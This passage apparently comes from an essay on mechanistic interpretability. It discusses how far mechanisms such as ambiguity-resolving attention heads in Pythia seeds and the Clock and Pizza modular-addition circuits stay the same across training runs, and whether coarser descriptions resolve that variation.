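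They did this at 154 checkpoints for each of nine runs of the 14-million-parameter model. The runs used the same data and settings but different seeds. In every run, the match with human ratings changed sharply at about the same point in training, and attention to the deciding word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Over a similar period, all the models came to prefer normal word order, such as "wooden beam" over "beam wooden". But the head that attended most strongly to the deciding word was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

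For these models, the timing does not help predict the layer. The best estimate for either layer is about 50%, and with only nine runs the true figure could be anywhere from roughly a quarter to four fifths.

It is less clear that the runs differ in mechanism. A head in layer 4 could do what a head in layer 3 does in another run. In the run that Rivière and Trott examined most closely, switching off the key heads made the model worse at distinguishing meanings. But the heads were sensitive to the position of the deciding word, which always came just before the ambiguous word in the original sentences, so they may largely have been attending to the previous word, whatever it was. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention to the previous word also begins to change at around step 1,000 in every seed of this model. The model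 also wasn't very good at the task, as its representations accounted for 15% of the variation in human ratings, compared with about 60% for the best Pythia model.

### Would a coarser description do?

Perhaps the runs seem to differ only because researchers describe them in too much detail. Biderman and colleagues argue that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same from run to run. On their view, the claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects states a detail that happens to be true of one model. The layer of a head that resolves ambiguous words would be the same sort of detail.

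There is good evidence that some coarse descriptions of mechanisms apply widely. Pythia's circuit for the Mary-and-John task kept its algorithm while individual heads changed roles. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found previous-token heads and induction heads in every run of a two-layer transformer, although some runs had one of each and others had two. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four runs of a similar model developed in much the same way, with slightly different boundaries between stages, though it examined only one run closely.

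Clock and Pizza may be versions of one algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and several groups together identify the answer.

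If every run shares such a description, researchers can start with a strong expectation about a new network. This helps them decide what to look for and counts against explanations that don't fit, such as a memorised table of sums, but it gives no reason to prefer Clock to Pizza. Which of the two a network uses may not matter to someone who only wants to know its answers, since both kinds solve the task, but it matters to anyone who plans to remove part of the network. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it always failed for certain differences between the two numbers, whereas the accuracy of a Clock network with one circle didn't depend on the difference.

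Testing the expectation also requires more runs than most studies provide. Even if all nine Pythia runs turned out to use the same coarse mechanism for ambiguous words, as many as 28% of all such runs could plausibly use a different one.

A coarser description doesn't solve the problem for brackets and questions. Counting and nesting are already coarse descriptions, and so are the linear and hierarchical rules. Researchers would learn little more from a description broad enough to cover both rules in either pair than that the network gets familiar examples right, which they knew before they looked inside. Biderman and colleagues themselves cite the bracket networks as a case where high-level mechanisms vary.

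Even when all runs learn in the same order and reach the same mechanism, the mechanism may not depend on that order. In Edelman and colleagues' Markov-chain task, networks learned the bigram solution with or without a long unigram stage.
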